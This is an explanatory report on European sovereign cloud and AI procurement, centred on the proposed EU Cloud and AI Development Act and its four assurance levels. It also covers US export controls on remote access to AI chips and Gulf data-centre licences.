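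Capacity is likely to limit these clouds more than the type of chip does. In September 2025 OpenAI and the German software company SAP announced a service for Germany's public sector, to run on a sovereign cloud that SAP operates with Microsoft's technology. They planned to expand it to 4,000 AI chips. That may be plenty for answering civil servants' questions, but it is about 0.25% of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2025, and too little to train a frontier model in a reasonable time.

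AWS GovCloud, which Amazon opened in 2011 for American agencies and their contractors, gives some idea of the long-term drawbacks of running a separate cloud. US citizens run it on American soil, and customers need separate accounts. It offers Claude through Bedrock, but new services and models have generally arrived later than in the ordinary regions.

GovCloud is also more expensive. In 2025 the list price of a common small virtual machine, the m5.large, was 12.1 cents an hour in GovCloud, 26 per cent more than the 9.6 cents charged in Oregon. At the same premium, 1,000 AI chips that normally rent for $3 an hour would cost about $33 million a year instead of $26 million. The premium for European buyers might differ, because they already pay more than Americans do for ordinary cloud services. The same machine cost 11.5 cents an hour in AWS's ordinary Frankfurt region.

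Amazon's GovCloud has two advantages that its European counterparts lack. Its main customer, the US government, buys enough to justify a separate cloud, and its owner and customers are under the same jurisdiction. GovCloud protects American agencies from foreign staff and lax handling of data, but it has never had to protect them from the US government.

CSIS argues that a country can have sovereign AI without a sovereign cloud, and that sovereign controls raise costs and slow growth. The argument is persuasive for a company that trains its own model, since it can keep a copy of the weights and move them to another cloud. It is less persuasive for a hospital whose AI service has to work every day, because even with a copy of the weights, the hospital would need somewhere to run the model.

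A sensible buyer might therefore use several kinds of cloud. For example, the tax authority could keep citizens' files at S3NS, run a modest open-weight model there, and let its programmers use the newest closed models in an ordinary cloud region for code that contains no personal data. This division becomes harder to maintain as the authority relies more on AI agents that search all its files.

### Who gains from the partnerships

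The French ventures bring money and skills to French companies. Geraud de Lescazes said that Thales wants to make S3NS the first European hyperscaler and that SAP, Europe's largest seller of online business software, already uses it. Microsoft says its ordinary business also benefits companies in France. By its own figures, its partners there earn nearly €6 for every euro it charges in the country.

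The partnerships also help the American companies reach new customers. Google has less than 10 per cent of the French cloud market and is not among the state's ten largest suppliers, according to its representatives. It could not sell its own cloud for sensitive data, but it supplies technology to that market through S3NS. Developers who build on S3NS also learn to use Google's tools.

Whether these partnerships help or harm European industry depends largely on which provider the customers would otherwise have chosen. When a ministry moves from Microsoft's ordinary cloud to S3NS, a French operator takes over work that an American one used to do. But if the ministry would otherwise have chosen OVHcloud or Scaleway, which develop more of their own software, the partnership has strengthened an American company's position.

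European alternatives to American clouds exist for at least some work. France's national health data platform has chosen Scaleway to replace Microsoft, its longtime host, a witness told an Assemblée nationale inquiry in April 2026. The inquiry's final report called the Microsoft arrangement a failure on every count, according to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*. It also estimated that about €1.5 billion a year of public spending on software benefits non-European companies.

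The European Commission has bought from both kinds of supplier. In April 2026 it awarded four sovereign cloud contracts worth up to €180 million in total, according to Lascano Tribin. Three went to providers that use mainly European technology. The fourth went to a group led by the Belgian telecoms company Proximus. This group uses S3NS and received a lower sovereignty rating than the others. The rating lets a buyer see the remaining dependence on Google and decide whether the wider choice of services justifies it. For a contract that includes advanced AI, it may well do so, at least until European providers have comparable models and enough chips to run them.

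## The EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act

The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), proposed on 3 June, would make public bodies across the EU buy cloud services according to a graded sovereignty rating, much as the Commission did for its own contracts that April. It would also speed up data centre construction. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must both approve the Act before it becomes law and may change much of it. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), a briefing for members, still listed it as legislation in progress on 18 November.

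### Too little capacity and too much dependence

The Commission wants to solve two problems. The EU has too few data centres, most of them in a few established hubs, and its cloud customers depend on foreign companies. European providers' share of the EU cloud market fell from 29 per cent in 2017 to 15 per cent in 2022 and has stayed there since. Meanwhile, the share of EU companies that buy cloud services rose from 18 per cent in 2014 to 53 per cent in 2025, according to the European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026).

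European providers' sales probably grew between 2017 and 2022, even though their market share halved. The worldwide market grew by about 35 per cent a year, according to the assessment. If Europe's market grew at that rate, it was about 4.5 times as large in 2022 as in 2017, and European providers' sales more than doubled.

European providers lost market share before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and their share has been flat since. By this measure, AI did not create Europe's dependence and has not yet made it worse. But the figure covers all cloud services, so European providers' share in AI could be lower.

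The Commission hired a group led by the consultancy Technopolis to gather evidence. The group carried out more than 60 interviews and received over 250 survey replies, and a public consultation brought another 436 responses. The Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which checks the quality of the Commission's impact assessments, met in January 2026 and found in its first opinion that the draft assessment did not sufficiently establish why European providers had fallen behind. The Board asked for an analysis of price, range of services, innovation and quality (*Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act*, 2026).

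A purchasing rule could give European companies a chance they deserve if customers stay with American clouds mainly because leaving is hard. But if customers chose those clouds because they were better, the rule would leave public bodies with worse services, at least until the European ones improved.

### The four assurance levels

The proposal sorts cloud services into four "Union assurance levels". The European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) sets out the conditions for each level, and a service at a higher level must also meet those of the levels below.

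| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Provider's own declaration | Independent audit, with a yearly review | As level 2 | As level 2 |
| Location | EU company; machines and customer data in the EU unless the customer asks otherwise | Staff and subcontractors in the EU too | As level 2 | As level 2, with no exceptions for sensitive data |
| Foreign owner | Allowed | Allowed if the provider has prevented foreign access, disruption and sanctions | Barred, unless the Commission has approved the owner's country | Barred |
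| Staff | Technical support can come from abroad, under controls | EU citizens available if the customer needs them | EU citizens | EU citizens |
| Software | No detailed rules | Full list of components; code audits; a plan for replacing foreign components | As level 2 | No foreign control over how components develop |
| Security certificate | None, but state-of-the-art standards | "Substantial" | "Substantial" | "High" |

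Level 1 would change little for American companies, which already have European subsidiaries and data centres. It seems aimed more at China. A foreign-owned provider must guarantee that its home country does not require it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them, and China requires roughly this kind of reporting.

The criteria don't cover hardware, so a provider can use Nvidia's chips at any level. Access to an AI system that runs on someone else's machines counts as a cloud service, but the system itself and its underlying model do not. An auditor would therefore check who hosts a model and who can see the prompts, but not who made the model.

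The assurance levels could also resolve the dispute that stalled the EU's cloud security certificate. The Commission plans to resume work on a certificate that covers only technical security, and to use the levels to deal with foreign control. Until the certificate exists, providers can use national ones.

### Which levels American companies could reach

Much of the argument will be about level 2. An American-owned provider must show that it has "prevented" foreign access to customer data and foreign disruption of the service, and that its owner cannot make it enforce foreign sanctions that have no basis in European law. Amazon could point to its separate staff in Brandenburg and to customers who hold their own encryption keys, but it could not promise that American law will never apply to Amazon. An auditor who took "prevented" literally might therefore fail every American-owned cloud, while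 one who accepted strong precautions might pass several.

The Commission has not settled whether the special versions sold by existing providers are sovereign enough. The proposal's preamble says they "do not address the core sovereignty issues", yet level 2 appears to leave room for them. The provider would choose and pay the auditor, although the fee could not depend on the result. The Commission would write the detailed audit rules later, and those rules may matter more than the wording of the law.

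A foreign-owned provider can qualify for level 3 only if the Commission approves its home country. That country must have no measures that could force a provider to disrupt service or to apply sanctions without a basis in European law. It must also not impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology, and it must open its public contracts to European cloud providers. The United States would struggle to meet at least the first condition, because a president can order American companies to stop serving a customer. Japan, Switzerland and Britain, with which the Commission discussed its plans, look like better candidates, though Britain also claims authority over some data stored abroad.

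The French companies that run American software have a better chance. France's SecNumCloud certificate limits foreign shareholdings, while the proposal's test is who controls the company, including through vetoes, board seats and commercial ties. Thales controls S3NS and Google has no vote in it, so S3NS could plausibly reach level 3. It would not reach level 4, because Google still decides how the software develops.

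Level 4 may also exclude almost all current AI computing, including computing that Europeans own. Nvidia's chips are exempt as hardware, but the drivers and other software they need are not, and Nvidia controls the development of that software. Read literally, the rule would exclude an entirely European cloud from level 4 if it rents out Nvidia chips. The Commission could avoid this by treating such software as part of the hardware. Otherwise, level 4 clouds might be able to store defence records but not run a large model on them.

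### How a public body would choose a level

Within a year of the law entering into force, and every two years after that, each member state would have to list the public activities that use cloud services and matter to "public order". These could be in sectors such as energy and health, or in policing, justice and defence. The state would choose level 2, 3 or 4 for each activity, based on how sensitive the data is and what would happen if a foreign state obtained it or interrupted the service. All other public-sector activities would need level 1.

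The Commission would set the method and could overrule a state that chose an unsuitable level. This would transfer considerable power to the Commission, because a state that trusts the US government could not simply rate all its activities at level 2. If an assessment required a public body to move to another service, the body would have at most 12 months to do so.

Providers would apply for recognition in the member state where they have their main establishment. That state's authority would have 60 days to examine the evidence, and the other states would then have 60 days to object. The Commission would settle any remaining disputes. A recognised service would go on a public list, and every public body in the EU could rely on it. If all went smoothly, recognition would take about four months after the audit.

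A public body could buy an unrecognised service only if no adequate recognised one existed, if a similar tender in the past year had attracted no suitable bids, or if following the rules would be disproportionately expensive.

### A hospital that wants an American model

Suppose a public hospital wants a model such as Claude to summarise patient records and draft discharge letters. It would use the model over the internet, so the rules would apply. Its purchasing options would depend on the level its government had chosen for this activity.

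At level 2, the hospital could use Claude on Amazon's sovereign cloud if Amazon passed the audit and Anthropic decided to offer the model there. Nobody could use the hospital's data to train an American company's AI system, a protection patients might value more than the ownership rules.

At level 3, a European-controlled company would have to run the service. The simplest choice would be an open-weight model, which could be American or Chinese because the model's origin does not matter. To offer Claude, Anthropic would have to give that company a copy of the model's weights, which would increase the risk of theft. At level 4, the hospital would face the problem with Nvidia's software.

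If the hospital found the available open models inadequate, it could use the first exemption to buy Claude from an unrecognised provider. It could not write the tender so narrowly that only Claude met the requirements. It would probably need to show, using its own records, that the open models made more mistakes that mattered to patients than Claude did.

This exemption is sensible, because a hospital should not have to use a model that misses drug allergies. But the exemption becomes easier to justify as American services get further ahead, so the law would have the least effect in the areas where Europe depends most on those services.

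None of the levels protects the hospital if a developer withdraws its model. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* notes that the sudden suspension of a leading American model nine days after the proposal strengthened the case for European sovereignty. Yet the proposed audit doesn't cover models, so a highly rated service could still depend on one that its developer could withdraw. An open-weight model would avoid this risk. The EESC, an advisory body of employers, unions and other groups, also warns that institutions may gradually lose the ability to work without such systems. A suspension would do less harm to a hospital if its doctors could still write discharge letters themselves.

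### Extra points for European suppliers

When public bodies buy innovative cloud services or AI systems, they would also have to award points for "Union added value". Bidders could earn these points by using European software, research or hardware, or by strengthening the European supply chain in other ways. Hardware would count here, although not towards the assurance levels. According to Eubelius' *The Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA)*, the duty to award these points would apply whatever the contract is worth.

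The Commission suggests a maximum of 15 points out of 120. That sounds small, but it could be worth a lot of money. Suppose that price carries 50 points, and that each bidder gets 50 times the lowest price divided by its own price. An American company bids €100,000 and gets all 50, while a European company bids P. If the European company gets all 15 added-value points, the American one gets none and they are equal in everything else, they tie when

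50 × 100,000 / P + 15 = 50, or P ≈ €143,000.

The European company could therefore charge up to 43 per cent more and still win. If the American company earned half the added-value points, the figure would drop to about 18 per cent. Under the proposal, the criterion must be "not decisive" in the award, but even a few points can decide a close contest.

Private companies in critical sectors, such as private hospitals, would not have to follow the purchasing rules at first. Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026) explains that they could voluntarily assess their cloud providers in a similar way, and that the Commission could later make these assessments compulsory for certain sectors. The Commission could also specify what those companies must do to reduce the risks it finds.

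This possible extension could matter more than the public-sector rules, because banks, energy companies and transport operators buy a lot of computing. It would give European providers some of the scale they lack. It would also impose the costs on companies that, unlike ministries, compete with foreign rivals. The Commission expects some regulated companies to copy the public sector's requirements even if they are not obliged to.

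### Tripling Europe's data centres

*Answer given by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen* (Virkkunen, 2026) sets out the aim of tripling the EU's data centre capacity by 2030 and meeting its needs by 2035. The proposal's introduction gives a looser deadline of five to seven years for the tripling, which means growth of 17 to 25 per cent a year. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled in each of 2024 and 2025, though from a much smaller base, so Europe's share of the world's AI computing could fall even if it met its target.

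Each member state where companies are building data centres would have to designate at least one "acceleration zone" within six months. The state would complete the general environmental and planning checks for the zone in advance and issue a basic permit covering every project there. A company would need only the permits specific to its site, and the authorities would have at most 12 months to decide on them. By 2030, the Commission wants operators across the EU to be able to get all their permits within 18 months.

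The basic permit does not cover connection to the electricity grid, which a large AI data centre needs. Member states would have to estimate each zone's energy needs so that grid companies could plan for them, but this would not guarantee a connection by any particular date. A company could get its building permit in a year and then wait much longer for power.

Faster permits could also worsen the second problem, Europe's dependence on foreign providers, because the zones would have to treat companies fairly and American hyperscalers have the most money to build in them. If European companies owned 15 of every 100 units of capacity today and the total grew to 300, they would need 90 units for a 30 per cent share. They would therefore have to build 75 of the 200 new units, or 37.5 per cent. If they built only 15 per cent of the new units, Europe would be as dependent as it is now, despite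 having three times the capacity.

The Commission could give some projects extra help as "strategic projects". They would have to meet two of five criteria, which include serving hospitals or research, using European chips, and relieving a serious local shortage, but do not include European ownership.

### The AI gigafactories

The planned AI gigafactories are very large, publicly supported computing centres for European companies and researchers. Commission president Ursula von der Leyen told EU leaders in November 2026 that Europe plans seven of them for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026). They are part of a programme separate from the proposed Act. The Act would require member states to include investment in such centres in their national strategies, but it relies on existing and planned EU funds and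 would not itself pay for them.

Seven centres at that price would cost a little over €4 billion each. Together they would cost roughly as much as one typical one-gigawatt AI data centre. One gigawatt is about half the capacity OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together would spend about as much as the seven centres cost in less than three weeks at their planned rate for 2026.

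The gigafactories could still be useful. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took little compute to train, so a group that knew the best methods could train a strong model at one of the seven centres. It would find it harder to pay for the many experiments that come before the final training run.

The proposal includes a scheme for frontier models that would help somewhat. If at least three member states pooled computing time for a project, the EU would match their contribution from its own supercomputers, as far as its capacity allowed. This might concentrate scarce chips on one or two serious attempts, although governments would be tempted to spread them over many.

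### What the rules would cost

The European Commission expects the act's benefits to outweigh its costs. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2026) lists savings from joint purchasing, open-source software, shared capacity and a single audit valid throughout the EU. Customers and providers would have to pay to adapt systems and follow new procedures, but most of these costs would be one-off. The summary gives no monetary figures for the savings or the costs.

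The Regulatory Scrutiny Board strongly doubted the calculations behind this. In January it called the draft's benefit-cost ratios "not plausible". The Commission submitted a revised draft in February, and the Board gave a second negative opinion. It thought the Commission still overestimated the benefits and left out transition costs. It also found that the results seemed to depend largely on a few arbitrary assumptions, including how much extra sovereign services would cost and how far each option would reduce risk. A second negative opinion is normally final, but the Commission can make a political decision to go ahead. On 8 May the Board approved a third version but still asked for the main totals to include the cost of moving to new providers.

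The 26 per cent premium for a common machine on AWS GovCloud gives a rough idea of the yearly cost. If the hospital needed 16 AI chips at $3 an hour each, it would normally pay about $420,000 a year, and a premium of that size would add about $109,000.

Whether the premium is worth paying depends on the chance of a cut-off. With a 1 per cent chance each year that a foreign order will stop the hospital's service, the premium pays for itself if a stoppage would cost more than about $11 million. At 0.1 per cent, the stoppage would have to cost more than $109 million. Nobody can estimate this chance with much confidence, because it depends on what future American presidents do. Changing the estimate can therefore make almost any level of protection look worthwhile or wasteful.

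### Who supports the proposal

In the Commission's consultations, data centre operators, public bodies and European cloud companies each supported measures they would gain from. The cloud companies supported the mandatory rules, hoping that audits would end "sovereign-washing" (selling a service as sovereign when it is not) and that joint purchasing would bring them larger customers. Data centre operators liked the faster permits, and public bodies liked the idea of sharing idle capacity.

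Foreign providers said they wanted the European market to stay open, including for public contracts. The Commission also held a roundtable with the American Chamber of Commerce. By November, according to European Parliament Research, several EU groups had backed the proposal, while critics, mostly from outside the EU, considered it discriminatory.

This complaint could become a trade dispute, which helps explain why the proposal mentions "public order" so often. A World Trade Organization agreement requires the EU to open many public contracts to foreign bidders, but it allows restrictions necessary to protect public order. The Commission relies on this exception, and its case is strong for police databases but weaker for a hospital's discharge letters. A member state that put too many activities at level 3 would therefore make the law easier to challenge.

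In December 2025 the member states, through the Council, called for common criteria for sovereign clouds, with highly critical uses in mind. The Commission went further by requiring level 1 for the whole public sector and keeping the power to overrule national assessments. The states that resisted French-style rules in the security certificate have reason to object to that power. They may find the levels easier to accept, because most public services would not need level 3 or 4.

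The effect on competition would vary by level. With a single audit for the whole EU, a small Polish or Portuguese provider would not have to meet a different standard in each country. At level 1, small companies' own declarations would count automatically. At levels 2 to 4, every provider would have to pay for the audit and its yearly review, which would burden small companies more. Level 3 would also exclude the largest bidders, so the remaining bidders could charge more unless several of them were strong.

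Before the proposal appeared, the Washington think tank CSIS argued for sovereign AI without a sovereign cloud. The proposal could produce the opposite, with a European company hosting the service and an American company controlling the model. That would still be progress for a government worried about who can read its data, but one worried about losing access to its AI would do better to start with the model, as CSIS suggests. It would also need computers that nobody could order shut down.

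### What each level protects against

| Risk | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign demand for data | Hardly reduced | Depends on encryption and how strict the audit is | Much reduced | Much reduced |
| Foreign order to stop service | Hardly reduced | Depends on whether local staff could and would carry on | Much reduced | Much reduced |
| End of foreign software updates | Not reduced | Provider has a plan for replacing the software | As level 2 | Largely removed |
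| Hackers | Ordinary good practice | Certified security | As level 2 | Stricter certificate |
| Withdrawal of a closed model | Not reduced | Not reduced | Not reduced | Not reduced |
| Loss of chip supplies | Not reduced | Not reduced | Not reduced | Not reduced |

Compared with level 2, level 3 adds protection from foreign governments but not a stronger security certificate. Level 3 makes sense for a prosecutor's files or a defence ministry's plans, while level 1 seems enough for a town's parking permits.

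Some of the rules could weaken security. Customer data includes logs of who used a service and when, which defenders compare across countries to find intruders. At levels 1 to 3, a public body can allow its customer data to leave the EU, but from level 2 upwards another condition forbids "in any case" the transfer of data generated by using the service. These conditions seem to conflict at levels 2 and 3. If the stricter one prevails, a security team in Tokyo or Seattle could not examine a European customer's logs, even if the customer wanted it to. An exception for security logs would solve this with little loss of sovereignty.

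The proposal handles outages better than many national rules do. It would require data to stay within the EU rather than within a single member state, so a Spanish hospital could keep a working copy in Germany. Public bodies could also join a "EuroCloud Federation" and lend one another spare capacity at cost. This would recover some of the savings lost by running separate national clouds, but only public bodies that own their hardware could lend capacity.

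### Is there enough European AI computing?

Simple AI assistants would not need an enormous number of chips. Suppose ten million public employees each have a model read and write 50,000 tokens, or about 37,500 words, in an eight-hour working day. Together they would use about 17 million tokens a second. If one chip handles 1,000 tokens a second, the service needs about 17,000 chips, or 35,000 with room for busy periods and breakdowns. European-controlled companies could probably provide that capacity within a few years if they had firm orders.

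AI agents could need far more computing power, because they may read hundreds of documents to finish one task. If they used 20 times as many tokens, the same employees would need about 700,000 chips. The seven gigafactories together would have the equivalent of somewhat over 700,000 H100s, based on Epoch AI's figures for cost and for OpenAI's computing power per gigawatt. Newer chips and more efficient models would reduce the number needed, but the gigafactories also have to serve companies and researchers.

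The capacity available at levels 3 and 4 today is probably far smaller. LUMI, the European supercomputer in Finland, has about 12,000 AI chips and exists mainly for research. OpenAI and SAP planned 4,000 chips for their German public-sector service. Many European neoclouds have already rented much of their capacity to the American hyperscalers.

Governments could regain some of that capacity by signing long contracts, and they have time to arrange them because the Commission expects a start-up period from 2028 to 2030. During that period, a state could move sensitive records and simple assistants to level 3 first, and wait to move its agents until European providers have enough chips to run them.

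## US control over AI chips abroad and the data centres in the Gulf

The EU's proposed sovereignty levels exempt hardware, so even a wholly European cloud could run on Nvidia's chips. American export law still applies to those chips after the sale, including when a buyer resells them or puts them to a new use. The US government has used this power mainly to keep advanced chips out of China and, since November 2026, also to restrict whom data centres in other countries may serve.

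A host country remains subject to this control even if it insists on a local owner. The US government takes a risk too, because every AI data centre it allows abroad puts chips, and often model weights, on another state's territory. Both problems have arisen in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which accepted American conditions to get chips for a giant AI campus, and where Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in March 2026.

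### Exporting a chip and renting out its use

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the president control the export of an item, its re-export from one foreign country to another, and its transfer within a foreign country. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the detailed rules and issues licences.

Renting out chips does not fit this scheme well. Suppose a Malaysian company lawfully buys 1,000 Nvidia chips and installs them near Singapore. A customer in Shanghai sends it a program and data over the internet, the chips run the program, and the results go back to the customer. The chips have not moved or changed owner, so on the traditional reading of the rules there is nothing to license. Cloud companies have built their compliance systems on that reading for nearly twenty years, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring in *House Passes Remote Access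 Security Act* (2026).

The reading caused less trouble when governments mostly worried about the chip itself, because somebody who rents an hour on a machine cannot take the chip apart or build it into a missile. An AI developer, however, needs only the computation. If the customer in Shanghai rents enough chips for long enough, it ends up with the weights of a trained model, which is what the chip controls were supposed to prevent.

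US export controls never left cloud access entirely unregulated. *Remote Access or Remote Possibility* (2026), by the law firm Freshfields, points out that a customer who gets access to controlled technology through the cloud may be receiving an export, and that Americans who support certain foreign activities may need a licence. But data centres in South-East Asia and the Middle East could generally rent advanced chips to companies that were not allowed to buy them, and some made this their main business.

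### Chinese customers in third countries

Newspapers have documented several such arrangements. In June 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that four Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives containing training data. They planned to use the data to build a model on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips.

Later cases were larger. The same newspaper reported in November 2025 that the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat had bought about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to serve INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai. A month later the Financial Times reported that Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, had arranged to use about 15,000 Blackwell chips owned by the Japanese company Datasection. Neither arrangement appears to have broken the export rules of the time.

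Smuggling the chips to China was already illegal. House Democrats are investigating whether officials mishandled a case of suspected diversion involving Megaspeed in Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, recently told a hearing that some of the company's chips had reached China despite the restrictions, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026).

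For the US government, chip smuggling is a worse problem than Chinese customers renting chips abroad, because a data centre in Osaka can cut off a customer the same day, but nobody in the United States can switch off a smuggled chip in Shenzhen. A complete ban on renting could push some buyers towards smugglers, which is a reason to license and monitor rentals instead. This argument does little to persuade people who think China should not get the computing power on any terms.

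### Checking the customer

In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers, much as banks do. The rule would have required the companies to collect names, addresses and payment details, and to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalised the rule when the Biden administration ended a year later.

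The proposal would have made it harder to rent a large cluster anonymously, but it covered only American providers and their resellers. Indosat and Datasection are neither, so they could have kept serving INF Tech and Tencent. A name and address also reveal little if the customer is a new company in Singapore whose owners are in China.

A more recent and less demanding bill, the Cloud Security Act, would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026), a report by the Indian news agency IANS. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the bill in June 2026. Because reporting would be voluntary, a provider could choose not to report a suspicious customer it makes money from.

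### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act is the main attempt to close the gap by statute. It would let BIS control "remote access", meaning a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from a different location. The controls would apply only if a company knew about the access or was negligent in not knowing.

The bill would leave BIS to decide which chips, countries and uses to cover, rather than banning anything itself. BIS could write a narrow rule on AI training or a very broad one. Supporters such as Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wrote to the Senate in February 2026, want BIS to be able to enforce the chip controls fully. The think tank IAPS also supports the bill, but argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud infrastructure too narrowly.

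An earlier version of the bill stalled in the Senate after its introduction in September 2024. The House passed the current version on 12 January 2026, and it went to the Senate Banking Committee. Freshfields thought in July that the bill had a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

So far this does not seem to have happened. Techkoll reports that the defence bill negotiators released on 8 December contains three other chip bills. The AI Overwatch Act is aimed at sales of Blackwell-class chips to China, the Chip Security Act at smuggling, and the Match Act at exports of chipmaking equipment. Both chambers still have to vote on the defence bill.

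As senators introduced it in 2025, the Chip Security Act would require a way to verify where exported chips are. This would help to catch smugglers, but it would not detect a customer in Shanghai renting a chip in Malaysia, because the chip would correctly report its location as Malaysia.

### The Diffusion rule of January 2025

The Biden administration tried a much broader approach in its last days. Its AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere, with generous exceptions for the United States and 18 allies, including Britain, France, Germany and Japan. China and other countries under an American arms embargo would have remained barred. Other countries, including the UAE, India, Switzerland and Poland, would each have been limited to about 50,000 H100s through 2027, not counting small orders and purchases by companies with special status.

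Trusted operator status, formally called "universal validated end user", favoured large American providers. A company from the United States or one of the 18 allies could apply for it. The company could then build data centres in most of the world without a separate licence for each shipment of chips, and its chips would not count towards the host country's limit. An American company had to keep at least half its AI computing in the United States, at most a quarter outside the United States and the 18 allies, and at most 7 per cent in any single country subject to a limit. It also had to meet strict conditions on physical security, staff, suppliers and reporting, including a demanding standard that the US government uses for its own clouds.

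A hyperscaler with the equivalent of two million H100s could therefore have put 140,000 of them in one country, nearly three times the combined limit for all ordinary buyers there. Companies from countries outside the allied group could apply for a separate status, but only for one country at a time and with a limit on the number of chips, so a local provider could have met every security condition and still had less room to grow than Microsoft.

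The security argument for this was that a few large companies with experience of government clouds are easier to inspect than hundreds of small ones, and have a lot to lose if the US government stops trusting them. But the percentages served economic and political aims as well as security, by keeping most of the computing in the United States and allied countries. They did not address how well a company guarded its chips.

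After protests from industry and American allies, BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, but it did not formally withdraw it until November 2026. During those 18 months, companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Meanwhile, the Trump administration promoted exports. In July 2025 it ordered the Commerce Department to set up a programme for "full-stack" packages, in which American companies jointly offer a foreign buyer chips, cloud services, models and applications. Like the trusted-operator status, the programme is meant to spread American technology through American companies, but it uses promotion and finance rather than the Diffusion rule's quotas.

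### The rule in force since November 2026

BIS restricted the rental of AI chips on 19 November 2026 without waiting for Congress. Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the Remote Access Security Act, had said when introducing it that the bureau "has no authority to require a license" for remote access, according to a statement from his office (2025). The new rule avoids this problem by regulating the shipment of chips to the data centre instead of the rental itself.

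A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that they will go to a data centre that supplies "significant" computing to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if a customer's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of those countries. The requirement applies worldwide, including to chips inside foreign-made servers, and it also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later.

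The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations it can do per second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works with. For an H100 this is about 989 × 16, or 15,800, so the threshold equals

12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s,

or about 330 of the newer B200s. INF Tech's 2,300 chips in Indonesia would exceed it seven or eight times over, and Tencent's 15,000 in Japan about 45 times.

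A company that stayed just below the threshold could not train a frontier model in any useful time. 760 H100s running at 40 per cent of their maximum speed would need more than ten years for a run of 10²⁶ operations. BIS also adds together data centres networked to work as a unit, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by splitting one training run across several sites. Inference is easier to split, so a Chinese company might still serve a finished model from many small, unconnected data centres.

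The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos or products for a user. BIS considers them a smaller threat, according to *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The exemption helps Chinese online shops and social media companies, but someone has to check that customers claiming it are not training language models on the same chips.

Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". This wording suggests that BIS's strongest leverage over a foreign data centre is the centre's need for more chips. Morrison Foerster also thinks some of BIS's claims about the legal status of past rentals could be contested. If a court rejected those claims, the Remote Access Security Act would matter much more, because it would give BIS direct authority over access.

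The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with an American headquarters or parent are exempt if the exporter files reports. If an American hyperscaler and a Malaysian company built neighbouring data centres, only the Malaysian company would need a licence for its chips. It might well get the licence, but customers would know that the American data centre was more likely to open on time.

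| | Diffusion rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Where chips need a licence | Almost everywhere, with exceptions for allies | China and other restricted countries, plus five added for diversion risk |
| Main numerical limit | About 50,000 H100s per country for most of the world | About 760 H100s' worth of computing for customers from embargoed countries, above which a licence is needed |
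| Advantage for American companies | Trusted-operator status with no fixed total | No licence in the five added countries |
| Model weights | Licences for the most advanced closed models | No general licence category |
| Status | Never enforced | In force; comments open until 19 January 2027 |

Unlike the Diffusion rule, the November rule lets most host countries buy as many chips as they can afford. But it is stricter about how their governments handle evasion. BIS says it will watch for governments that tolerate it, and lists import restrictions and new licence requirements among the possible consequences. Malaysia's government may be happy for a local company to serve a Chinese customer, but the company's access to the chips it needs may still depend on American law.

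### The Abu Dhabi campus

The UAE and Saudi Arabia have long been among the restricted countries, so even American companies need licences to send advanced chips there. The two governments have money, energy and land, and want to become major suppliers of AI computing. They announced their largest deals during President Trump's visit in May 2025, the same week that BIS dropped the Diffusion rule.

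The biggest project is a campus in Abu Dhabi planned for 5 gigawatts, more than two and a half times OpenAI's worldwide capacity at the end of 2025. G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company whose chairman is the UAE's national security adviser, is building it. OpenAI and Oracle are to operate a 1-gigawatt section of the campus called Stargate UAE, with Nvidia supplying the chips. The partners planned to open the first 200 megawatts in 2026.

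The licences have covered far fewer chips than the planned data centres would need. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the server and cooling, 35,000 chips need about 70 megawatts. That is about a third of the capacity of Stargate UAE's first stage and less than 2 per cent of the full campus's. Microsoft, which was building separately in the UAE, had received its own licences.

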